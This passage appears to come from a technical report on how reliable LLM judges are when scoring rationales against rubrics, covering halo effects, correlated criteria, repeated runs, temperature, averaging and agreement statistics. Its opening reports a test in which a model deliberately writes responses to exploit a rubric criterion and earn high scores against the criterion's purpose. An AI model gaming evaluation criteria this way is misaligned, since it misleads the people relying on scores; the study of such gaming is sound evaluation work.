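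The gaming check can find faults that measuring agreement between judges would miss. A model sees the criterion and writes a response to exploit it. The judge scores the response, and a separate model decides whether a high-scoring response violates the criterion's purpose. In one set of tests, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Roy and colleagues then edited the criteria, for instance by listing things that should earn no credit or by capping the score when a key fact is wrong. The success rate fell to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed (Krippendorff's alpha went from .531 to .519).

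Rationales can be gamed in the same way. Chang and colleagues warn that judges of investment rationales may reward text that mimics the rubric's language, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

### How much five correlated scores contain

Careful review does not guarantee that the scores will be independent. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, began with seven general criteria for consulting reports. A consultant with more than 15 years of experience revised them specifically to remove overlap, which left five. Former consultants then used the five criteria to score 210 reports by three AI agents from 0 to 3, with one person scoring each report. These are the correlations between the criteria:

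| | Data integrity | Analytical rigor | Relevance | Execution precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical rigor | .62 | | | |
| Relevance | .54 | .58 | | |
| Execution precision | .74 | .70 | .56 | |
| Format | .45 | .59 | .66 | .54 |

The average is about .60. Principal component analysis shows what this means for the amount of information in the scores. It finds the weighted combination of the criteria that captures as much of their variance as possible, called the first component. If all five criteria have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of the first component is

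$$\frac{1 + 4r}{5} = \frac{1 + 4 \times 0.60}{5} = 0.68$$

With five independent criteria, the share would be 20%. Here one number carries 68% of the variance, and the other four components have about 8% each. The actual correlations in the table also give 68%. A common way to express this as an effective number of dimensions is to square the sum of the component variances and divide by the sum of their squares:

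$$\frac{5^2}{3.4^2 + 4 \times 0.4^2} \approx 2.0$$

By this measure, the five scores contain about as much independent information as two uncorrelated scores. Asthana and colleagues similarly suggest that two or three underlying factors produced the five scores.

The loss matters most to people who want to use the separate scores. Suppose that the reliability of every criterion score is .80. The reliability of the difference between two of them is then

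$$\frac{0.80 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.50$$

Half of the variance in such differences would be noise. So if a rationale gets a 3 for rigor and a 2 for relevance, the shop should be cautious about concluding that relevance is the rationale's weak point, even though each score is fairly reliable by itself.

Language-model judges can produce much higher correlations. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers to difficult requests. Most of the criteria had correlations above .93. If five criteria all correlated with one another at exactly .93, the first component would account for 94% of the variance, and the separate scores would be almost useless for diagnosis.

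Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the judges' overall verdicts followed from their scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic calculation as a regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *o* is the overall verdict on response *i*, *f* is its score on criterion *j*, and the β's are the best-fitting weights. A second version adds curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The share of variance explained by the better version is called schematic adherence, and it ranged from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. For DeepSeek's model, no reasonable weighting of the criteria explains most of the variation in its verdicts. Some of the unexplained variation may be random rather than the result of hidden preferences. Both judges are also now old models.

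### Why correlation does not prove halo

Even a perfect rater may give correlated scores across criteria, because good rationales may be good in several ways. A model that understands the refund policy is likely to state it accurately, include its conditions and explain it clearly, while a confused model may fail at all three.

One fault can also cause another. In the consulting benchmark, data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation, and one obvious reason is that calculations from invented figures give wrong results. An automated analysis of the graders' comments found that for 34 of the 210 reports, the agent had apparently not read the client's files. Such a report deserves low scores on most criteria. But one person gave each report all five of its scores, so halo may also have contributed, and the correlations cannot separate its effect from that of related faults.

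Correlated criteria can still matter to individual decisions. Asthana and colleagues accepted a report only if it averaged at least 2.5 on the rubric, had no zeros, and passed at least 80% of a separate list of factual checks. Twelve of the reports that passed enough checks had exactly one criterion below 2, and none met the standard for acceptance. The low score was for execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Execution precision and data integrity were the two most closely correlated criteria, but in nine reports one was below 2 and the other was not. Merging them would have lost that information.

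Asthana and colleagues conclude that without those three criteria, the benchmark would have wrongly accepted all twelve reports. This may be too strong, because some of the twelve might have failed anyway. Another 13 reports passed the checks and had no score below 2, but their averages were too low for acceptance. Neither analytical rigor nor relevance was ever the only criterion with a low score, although they may still help distinguish good reports from excellent ones.

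### Damaging one quality at a time

A stronger test is to alter one quality of a text and see which scores change. Suppose the shop edits the kettle rationale to say that faulty goods qualify for a refund for two years instead of one. The accuracy score should fall, but the argument is as easy to follow as before, so the clarity score should stay about the same. If both fall, the judge may be scoring a general impression.

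In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this test for generated text. They defined 11 aspects of quality and designed 18 ways of damaging a text, each meant to affect particular aspects. The LLM judges of the time confused the criteria, even after the researchers had clarified vague and inconsistent definitions. Hu and colleagues also had people assess the damaged texts, which matters because an edit may affect more than its designer intended.

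Newer results are more encouraging, though they come from a different kind of rater. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a scoring model with a separate trained output for each of five qualities, including accuracy, clarity and coverage. The researchers had a language model damage 200 responses in one quality at a time, and people checked and corrected the edits. In every set, the score for the damaged quality fell the most on average, so the five outputs measure at least partly different things. There could still be some halo, since the other scores could also have fallen too far. A judge that only follows a written prompt may also separate the qualities less well.

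Some movement in the other scores is legitimate. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) disrupted one part of a stock-prediction system at a time and had judges score the system's behavior on six dimensions. Every disruption significantly lowered the intended score. The other five scores moved by an average of 0.32 points, and by 0.5 when the system took contradictory actions. The paper argues that no movement would be suspicious, because an early mistake affects the system's later decisions. That is reasonable, but then the amount of movement cannot prove halo unless someone has established how much the other scores should move without it.

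A judge should also ignore changes that do not matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, combined both requirements. Their seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed whether the claim was justified, and human annotators decided which edits did so. The two measures are

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{irrelevant edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{relevant edit})$$

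A judge that always gives the same verdict would have a perfect *S* and an *R* of 0, so neither measure is enough by itself. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set the cutoffs between verdicts to compare judges at a similar *S*. With *S* at .945, *R* was only .319, meaning the judges almost always ignored irrelevant edits but missed about two-thirds of the relevant ones.

The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim broader, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", than edits that made it more certain, such as deleting a "may" or a stated condition. The difference in *R* was .121, and all seven judges showed it. This matters for rating rationales, since the judge in the kettle example also gave full marks for accuracy to a statement that left out a condition.

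Researchers can also keep the response fixed and change the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations in which a model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite. A response that met the original criterion should fail the reversed one, but the verdict changed for only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma wrote the response and 32.2% when LLaMA did. The judge's verdicts may have depended mostly on the response as a whole and little on the criterion. Some criteria may also not have been properly reversed, since a small model rewrote them and the researchers checked them only qualitatively.

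### Measuring halo in essay scores

*LLM Judges as Raters* tried to measure halo directly by fitting a Rasch model and checking whether the residuals of a judge's scores for the same essay were still correlated. This is a better measure than the plain correlation between criteria, which was .54 to .74 even for trained human raters.

The first comparison suggested that judges had more halo than people. But the judges had scored Brazilian essays on five competencies, while the people had scored English essays on different traits. For a second comparison, the judges therefore scored two sets of English essays on the same traits as the people, and halo was calculated for everyone together.

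| | Two trained people | Judges, range | Judges, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | .36 and .47 | .07 to .36 | .19 |
| Second set of essays | .53 and .59 | .27 to .58 | .37 |

No judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two people on either set, so there is no credible evidence that judges are more prone to halo than trained people. The author still regards the question as open because he ran the second comparison after seeing the result of the first, and because the measure is very sensitive to how it is calculated. When he analyzed the people's scores separately, their halo was only .00 to .26. Comparing halo figures from different studies would therefore be a mistake.

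### One request or several

The audit also tested whether scoring each criterion in a separate request, which Autorubric does to limit halo, reduces it. With six inexpensive judges on the Brazilian essays, median halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. Some halo remained, perhaps because the judge still reads the whole essay for each request, so a general impression of the text can affect every score.

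Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch) compared separate and joint scoring in September 2026, using three judges on nine sets of texts that people had already scored. Under both methods, the judge gave a verdict on every criterion, with the same wording. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within 5 percentage points. Seven comparisons were inconclusive, and four showed a significant difference, two favoring each method. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the two differences favoring joint scoring remained significant in the main test, both on essays by learners of English.

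Those gains provide little evidence about halo. Joint scoring raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the essays from 14% to 20%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 30% to 36%, so both judges were still wrong most of the time. Luna's scores were 1.28 levels too low on average before joint scoring and 1.05 too low with it, which suggests that part of its improvement came from scoring less harshly. The effect also varied by criterion, with Luna's accuracy rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but falling from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

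The two methods can be similarly accurate on average and still give different verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch also repeated joint scoring on about a tenth of the texts to see how often verdicts changed when the method stayed the same.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between methods | Verdicts that changed when joint scoring was repeated | Cost of separate scoring relative to joint |
|---|---|---|---|
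| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 times |

About half or more of the changes between methods could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. On the repeated texts alone, changing the method added 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points of disagreement. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, so an update to a judge could explain some of this added disagreement.

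Separate scoring needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much, mainly because the judges reason about and explain each verdict under either method. These results give someone who needs only a total score little reason to pay more. The case for separate requests is stronger when people will act on the individual criteria, for instance to decide whether a model's rationales need better facts or clearer writing.

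## What does the spread across repeated runs show?

Rao and Callison-Burch could judge the effect of separate requests only because they had also repeated joint scoring with nothing changed. Repeated runs provide a baseline by showing how closely one judge's scores agree when the prompt stays the same. Published figures for this agreement range from poor to nearly perfect, and much of the difference comes from the researchers' choice of tasks and statistics.

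### What counts as a repeat

Each run needs a separate request, which the Visa study may not have used for its judges. The text, the prompt and the order of the texts must stay the same across runs. Researchers also need to record the temperature, any other settings and the exact model version, and to keep every individual score.

The version matters because companies often update the model behind a name. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult requests from Arena-Hard. The main runs all used one fixed version on one day in October 2026. Earlier runs in May and August used a name that did not fix the version, and Yorke warns that the model may have changed in between. *LLM Judges as Raters* had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection, to detect silent updates from changes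 in those scores.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The runs were not strict repetitions, because the two answers appeared in random order each time. Random order makes the overall verdict fairer, but it also causes some of the changes between runs.

### What temperature 0 does

Setting the temperature to 0 is the easiest way to make a judge's repeated verdicts agree. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, 2024) had three small judges choose the best of five answers, 100 times for each of 55 questions. Every judge had a reliability of exactly 1 at temperature 0, while reliability ranged from .42 to .80 at higher temperatures. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call the perfect reliability at temperature 0 "fixed randomness". Repeating the request will not reveal a wrong verdict if the judge gives the same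 one every time.

Suppose the kettle judge writes a comment before it scores completeness. At temperature 1, the comment has a 40% chance of opening with the missing proof of purchase, in which case the judge gives 1. It has a 30% chance of opening with the refund policy and a 30% chance of opening with the leak, and in both cases the judge gives 2. The judge therefore gives 2 in 60% of runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable opening, so it gives 1 every time. That matches the expert's score for completeness, but slightly different probabilities would have made the judge give 2 every time.

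On hosted models, temperature 0 often fails to make scores repeatable. Yorke used temperature 0, but the outcome of the comparison still changed on 21.2% of requests when GPT-4.1 judged them again with the same instructions. *MÖVE* also fixed the seed, the number used to make a program's random choices repeatable, and its judge's scores still varied over ten runs. In Yagubyan's tests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of runs that differed from a judge's most common verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

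As with essays, a higher temperature seems to do little harm to a judge's average scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the responses' known levels of sycophancy stayed at about .88. This was an easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging removed much of the noise. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that two judges' agreement with people hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.

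Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, go further and conclude that turning off sampling, the random choice of words, makes judges less accurate. Their judges classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original articles. These are the accuracy figures, averaged over the two classes.

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
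| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The figures give little support to that conclusion. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is no more than the standard deviation between ordinary runs. The gain from a majority vote is more convincing, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen, whose votes were more accurate than any of their single runs. The results therefore offer modest support for sampling several times and combining the answers, but hardly any for choosing a single sampled run over one with sampling off.

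### Rewording the prompt

When a verdict changes after someone rewords the prompt, the cause may be the new wording or ordinary chance. Yorke separated the two by running every version of the instructions at least twice. With the default version, 21.2% of outcomes changed on a repeat. With a version that told the judge to put accuracy first, 19.3% did. Between the two versions, 26.9% of outcomes differed, so the excess over ordinary variation was

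$$26.9 - \frac{21.2 + 19.3}{2} \approx 6.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Most of the apparent effect of the new instructions was therefore variation that would have occurred without them. Someone who had run each version once would have seen only the 26.9%.

Yorke also tested a version that asked for the verdict without any reasoning. This version was much more repeatable, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing across runs. But 41.6% of its outcomes differed from the default ones, 28.2 percentage points more than ordinary variation explains, mainly because the judge called a tie on 43.5% of requests, up from 18.5%. The experiment had no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show which version judged better. This version also left out several other instructions, so the missing reasoning may not fully explain the differences.

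Yagubyan compared two prompts meant to be equivalent, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each verdict came from 20 runs, too few to settle a close comparison, so some of the five might have changed without any rewording.

### Why the studies disagree

These are the main results for judges that repeated a task with the same instructions.

| Study | Task | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
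| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Choose the better of two chatbots in a conversation, or call a tie | Krippendorff's alpha of .27, .51 and .56 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Decide whether a summary is consistent with its source | Alpha of .33, .63 and .79 |
| Yagubyan | Choose the better of two strong answers, or call a tie | One run matches the 50-run verdict 86.6% of the time |
| Yorke | Say which of two answers is better, and by how much | The winner or tie stays the same on 78.8% of requests |
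| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Score one answer from 0 to 100 | Three identical scores for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers |

The judges in the three studies of comparisons were closer in consistency than the reported figures suggest. Haldar and Hockenmaier's alpha of .56 is for Qwen3, which gave the same verdict in all three runs for 61.3% of conversations. If the remaining verdicts all split two to one, two randomly chosen runs would agree 74% of the time. Yagubyan's 86.6% compares one run with a majority, which is easier to match than another single run. If every question had the same 13.6% chance of a minority verdict, two single runs would agree about 76% of the time. Yorke's comparable figure is 79%. By this rough calculation, judges in all three studies change between a fifth and a quarter of their verdicts from one run to another, although Haldar and Hockenmaier's other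 two judges did worse.

Alpha is lower than these percentages because it corrects for chance agreement, and the correction can be large when nearly all verdicts are the same. In *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), judges repeated 99.80% of their verdicts on one yes/no question, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two ratings, was only .523. Almost every text had passed, so chance alone would have produced nearly perfect agreement. A low alpha or kappa can therefore mean either that a judge is inconsistent or that the texts differed little on what it was judging, so researchers need to publish the raw percentage as well.

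The spread also depends on the task. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. In 14 of the 29 pairs, an average of 2.9% of runs went against the majority. In the other 15, the average was 23.6%. Yorke also found disagreement concentrated among close cases. When an earlier run had ended in a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a repeat, compared with 4.3% and 5.5% at the two widest margins. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's judges had a reliability of about .99 on an easy task, marking answers correct or incorrect when the prompt supplied the right answer.

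The 97.3% is harder to explain. A scale with 101 possible scores should make exact repeats less likely, so the judge, Llama 3 8B, may have used only a few round numbers. The temperature may also have been very low, but the study doesn't report it. The answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and many may have been so poor that they were easy to score. The figure would be a bad guide to how consistently a current judge scores good rationales, though none of this makes it wrong.

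### Steady verdicts with shifting reasons

Shergadwala studied both the verdicts of LLM judges and the reasons they give. Models wrote 320 texts for two personnel tasks, performance reviews and career statements. Four judges answered yes/no questions about each text 90 times at temperature 0, giving a short justification each time. For each group of questions, average agreement between verdicts was at least 99.3%.

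A program extracted the main number, quotation or claim from each justification and grouped those that matched. The measure of stability is the largest group's share of the runs.

| Question | Runs that gave the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is the review no longer than 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

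The low stability figures indicate a clear fault only when there is a single correct reason for the verdict. If a judge counts 185 words in one run and 192 in another and says yes both times, at least one count is wrong, even if the text is well under the limit. But if it quotes "transform" from the career statement in one run and "lead" in another, both may be good evidence that the statement is action-oriented. Shergadwala's advice to leave word counts and similar checks to ordinary software is sensible in any case.

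These justifications are also rationales, and a company that keeps them as a record of why texts passed would be storing one of several accounts the judge might have given. Someone who compared only the verdicts would not see that the accounts can differ.

### How much averaging helps

Averaging makes the result steadier, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. Averaging *n* runs divides the variance between runs by *n*, so if *r* is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average is

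$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, provide a real case. They asked models to plan an asteroid-mining mission, a problem from an international competition in trajectory design. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the plans against 26 true/false criteria written by experts who had competed. It scored 20 of GPT-5's plans five times each, and one run had a reliability of .748. For the average of five runs, the formula gives

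$$R_5 = \frac{5 \times 0.748}{1 + 4 \times 0.748} = \frac{3.74}{3.992} \approx 0.937$$

which is the figure that del Campo and colleagues report. The same formula predicts the results for other numbers of runs.

| Runs averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | .748 |
| 2 | .856 |
| 3 | .899 |
| 5 | .937 |
| 10 | .967 |

A second run raises reliability by .108, while going from five runs to ten raises it by only .030. The reliability of a single run is uncertain because it is estimated from 20 plans. Its 95% confidence interval runs from .59 to .87, so the reliability of the five-run average could be between .88 and .97.

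The formula assumes that each run makes independent errors, so it would overstate the benefit of extra runs if a judge wrote all its scores in one response and made them similar. The formula also explains why Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no significant change in alpha when they tried up to ten runs. Alpha describes how well single runs agree, so extra runs only estimate it more precisely, even though they make the average of the runs more reliable.

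These figures describe only one judge. In a separate test, del Campo and colleagues had several models score ten plans from each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave GPT-5's plans an average of 15.88 out of 26, while GPT-5 gave the same plans 10.75. Both judges could have a reliability of .937 and still differ by about five points.

### What averaging leaves

Suppose a judge scores a rationale 0.5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs. The root-mean-square error combines the two:

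$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{0.5^2 + \frac{0.3^2}{n}}$$

| Runs averaged | Random part of the error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The first ten runs remove most of the random error but reduce the total error by only about an eighth. The next 90 runs reduce the total error by less than 0.01.

Llama 3 8B in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* is an extreme case of a consistent but inaccurate judge. Its repeated scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 0.28 on the 100-point scale, but its scores were on average 23 points higher than people's and had a correlation of only .275 with them. Careless human scoring cannot explain the gap, because nine people scored every answer and their scores had an average correlation of .967 with one another. The other judge, Qwen2.5 7B, repeated its exact score less often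 but was closer to people, with scores 9.5 points too high and a correlation of .340, so consistency would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two. Both models are small, and the errors that persist across runs would probably be smaller with a stronger judge.

A majority vote over repeated runs can make the result worse. Suppose that in only 40% of runs, a judge detects that the kettle rationale leaves out proof of purchase. A single run is then right 40% of the time, but a majority of 11 runs is right only 25% of the time. If the judge detected the omission in 60% of runs, the majority would be right 75% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more frequent verdict more likely to be the final one, which is why it helped Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges, which were right more often than not.

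The same caution applies to Yagubyan's finding that a majority of 11 runs matches the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The paper describes the remaining outcomes as incorrect, but the 50-run verdict comes from the same judge, and the study had no correct answers or human ratings for these pairs. The 95% therefore shows how quickly a judge's majority settles, whether or not it settles on the right answer.

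### People who rate the same text twice

A person's second rating is harder to interpret than a judge's second run, because the person may remember the first rating. A judge has no memory of earlier requests unless the system passes on earlier conversations. Memory can inflate a person's self-agreement considerably. Suppose someone remembers half of the rationales and gives them the same scores, then matches their earlier scores on 60% of the rest. Their measured self-agreement would be 80%, although their fresh judgments agree only 60% of the time.

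Waiting longer weakens the memory, but after a month of checking refunds, a clerk may also have learned more about the policy or become stricter. People also tire, so they may read a rationale less carefully near the end of a long batch than they did near the beginning. A fair test would mix the repeated texts with new ones, change their order, keep the batches short and record the delay. LLM judges don't tire between requests, but a model update can suddenly change how they score.

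Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that researchers in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnosis routinely report how well raters agree with themselves, but existing benchmarks for generated text have no such data. The closest example is Narayanan's study, in which experts rated a set of news summaries in two rounds. Agreement between the experts rose from a kappa of .41 in the first round to .71 in the second. The experts had seen one another's scores in between, so the rise does not show how consistent each expert was.

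Without these data, comparisons between people and judges can mislead. Yagubyan compares the judges' self-agreement of 86% with published figures of 81% and 66% for people, but the human figures measure agreement between different people. Two people can disagree because their standards differ, even if each would give the same rating again. A fair comparison would use a judge's repeated verdicts and one person's repeated verdicts on the same texts.

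Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest that human self-agreement would set an upper limit on what to expect from a judge. It would be a useful benchmark but not a strict limit, because a judge at temperature 0 can easily be more consistent than any person, though that would not make it a better rater.

### Choosing the number of runs

A small pilot can show how much a judge's scores vary. Scoring 20 rationales three times each is better than scoring one rationale ten times. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from ten scores is typically off by about 24%. Combining the spread from 20 rationales with three runs each cuts that error to about 11%, if the scores for each rationale vary by similar amounts. The pilot also shows which rationales get unsteady scores.

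One run per rationale is often enough to compare the average quality of two models' rationales, because random errors largely cancel out across texts. Del Campo and colleagues used single runs for their main comparison because they had about 100 plans from each model. In Yorke's study, 105 outcomes changed between the first two runs, but 56 moved toward one model and 49 toward the other, so the total score moved by only about one point out of 100. Even a shift of that size is too large when two models have close scores. On a leaderboard of 28 models, three identical runs put the same model in 11th, 7th and 11th place. *MÖVE* also found uncertainty over ten runs about as large as the gaps between neighboring models. When the gap is that small, the whole comparison should be repeated or the result treated as a tie.

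Ranking individual rationales takes more runs. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the number needed for a target reliability *R*:

$$n = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

To reach a reliability of .90, del Campo and colleagues' judge would need 3.03 runs, so three would be almost enough. Yagubyan also had the two judges score each answer separately from 1 to 10. Single scores had a reliability of .575 for GPT-4o-mini, which would need seven runs to reach .90, and .774 for GPT-4.1-mini, which would need three. These numbers apply only to texts that differ as much as those studied. Nearly equal rationales would need more runs, and ranking them might not be worth the extra runs.

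For verdicts such as pass or fail, Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs, 20 for published research and 50 for important decisions. Using the same number for every text wastes money, since the easy comparisons in that study reached 95% agreement with the 50-run verdict after three runs, while 50 runs were not enough for the hard ones. Yagubyan also suggests running everything five to ten times and repeating only the close cases, which costs less. Researchers should fix the rule for extra runs in advance, so that they don't keep repeating until they get the result they want. If a case is still close to evenly split after many runs, reporting it as "undecided" is more accurate than reporting a narrow majority.

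When a decision depends on a cutoff, the number of runs needed depends on how far the average is from that cutoff. If the distance is *d* and the standard deviation between runs is *s*, about (2*s*/*d*)² runs will put the average two standard errors from the cutoff. The kettle rationale averaged 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.58. With a pass mark of 7, the formula gives 5.4, so six runs should be enough to show that this judge's average is above the mark. But the expert gave the rationale a 6, which would fail. If the shop's judge often differs from its expert by a point or more, rationales this close to the pass mark should go to a person, however steady the judge's scores are.

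## What does agreement with people, reference answers or other judges show?

Deciding whether the shop's judge or its expert is right about the kettle rationale takes evidence from outside the judge, which repeated runs cannot provide. Researchers compare a judge's output with people's ratings, known correct answers or the verdicts of other judges. They usually summarize the comparison in a single figure, which can make a bad judge look good or a good one look bad.

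### Correlation ignores constant gaps

The usual correlation between two raters' scores *x* and *y* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark each rater's own average. The formula uses only distances from those averages, which is why it ignores a constant gap. Squeezing all the scores closer together does not change the result either. Suppose an expert and two judges score four rationales.

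| Rater | Scores | Correlation with the expert | Average gap | Passes at a mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2, 4, 6, 8 | | | 2 |
| Judge A | 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, 9.5 | 1 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Judge B | 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5 | 1 | +1.75 | 4 |

Either judge would work perfectly for choosing the best rationale, but Judge B would be useless for deciding which ones to send back because it passes everything. The average gap and the spread of each rater's scores should therefore appear next to any correlation.

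### Kappa depends on how common each label is

Kappa compares the observed share of agreement with the share expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two clerks check 100 rationales. Both pass 90 of them, and they split on the other 10, with each clerk failing five that the other passes. They agree 90% of the time. But each clerk passes 95% of the rationales, so by chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.95 of them and both fail 0.05 × 0.05, which adds up to 0.905. Kappa is then

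$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05$$

If two other clerks both pass 45 rationales, both fail 45, and disagree on 10, with each clerk passing 5 of those, they also agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement is only 50%, so kappa is 0.80.

The negative kappa is fair in one way, since the first two clerks never agreed that a rationale was bad. But it doesn't show that they read the rationales carelessly, because with so few failures, ten disagreements are enough to make their agreement look no better than chance. Percent agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. A judge that passed every rationale would agree with either of these clerks 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

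Reporting the full counts avoids both mistakes. Of the rationales that at least one clerk failed, both clerks failed 0 of the 10 in the first pair and 45 of the 55 in the second. A shop that wants to catch bad rationales should look at these numbers first.

### Noisy reference scores limit the correlation

A judge cannot correlate perfectly with reference scores that are partly noise. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, the observed correlation is

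$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{reference}}}$$

where the *R*'s are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores and the true correlation is the one they would have without noise. Suppose the judge's scores have a reliability of .90. One expert scores each rationale, with a reliability of .60, meaning that 60% of the variance would recur with another equally qualified expert. Even a judge with a true correlation of 1 could then reach only

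$$\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.60} \approx 0.73$$

An observed correlation of .55 would mean a true correlation of about .55 / .73, or .75. If three experts scored every rationale, the reliability of their average would be .82 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the observed correlation would rise to about .64 even though the judge was the same. So two studies that report .55 and .64 may have tested equally good judges.

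Dividing by the limit in this way, known as correcting for attenuation, can make a judge look better than it is. If the experts and the judge both give long rationales extra credit, their errors are not independent, and the correction inflates agreement that comes partly from this shared bias. A reliability estimated from a few dozen rationales is also so uncertain that the corrected figure can be far too high or too low, sometimes above 1. Reporting the observed correlation and the reliability of the reference scores separately is safer.

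### Reliability figures that need no reference

Good reference scores are expensive, so evaluators may prefer a statistic that needs only the judge's own verdicts. KR-20, the coefficient that Zhu calculated for Claude Haiku 4.5's checklist verdicts, is one of these:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

*K* is the number of points on the checklist, *p* is the share of answers that get credit for point *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the total scores. The sum in the numerator is the variance the totals would have if the points were unrelated. The coefficient is high when the totals vary much more than that, which happens when some answers contain most of the points and others contain few.

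Zhu's answers really contained 5.5 of the ten checklist points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.16. Treating every point as equally common gives roughly

$$\frac{10}{9}\left(1 - \frac{10 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{2.16^2}\right) \approx 0.52$$

This calculation uses only the correct totals, not any judge's scores. The exact figure is .5231 for the correct verdicts and .5223 for Haiku's. If the answers had all been about equally good, even a perfect judge would have had a coefficient near 0. That is why the coefficient ranged from .01 to .68 in Zhu's simulations. Simulated judges with error rates of 10% and 20% had almost the same coefficient, .451 and .457, because the second scored a more varied set of answers.

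To fix this, Zhu also calculates every such statistic on the correct verdicts, which gives the value an error-free judge would get on the same answers. These are the results for two other borrowed statistics, with a pass mark of five points.

| Statistic | Haiku's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | .522 | .523 |
| Dependability index | .600 | .543 |
| Livingston-Lewis accuracy | .812 | .781 |
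| Share of pass/fail decisions that were right | .928 | 1 |

The dependability index compares how far the answers lie from the pass mark with how much their scores would vary on other checklist points. Livingston-Lewis accuracy estimates how often an answer's pass or fail result would match the result from a much larger pool of points, which is treated as correct. Both are reasonable ways to assess a checklist, but neither can be used to grade the judge, because the flawed judge scored higher than a perfect one on both.

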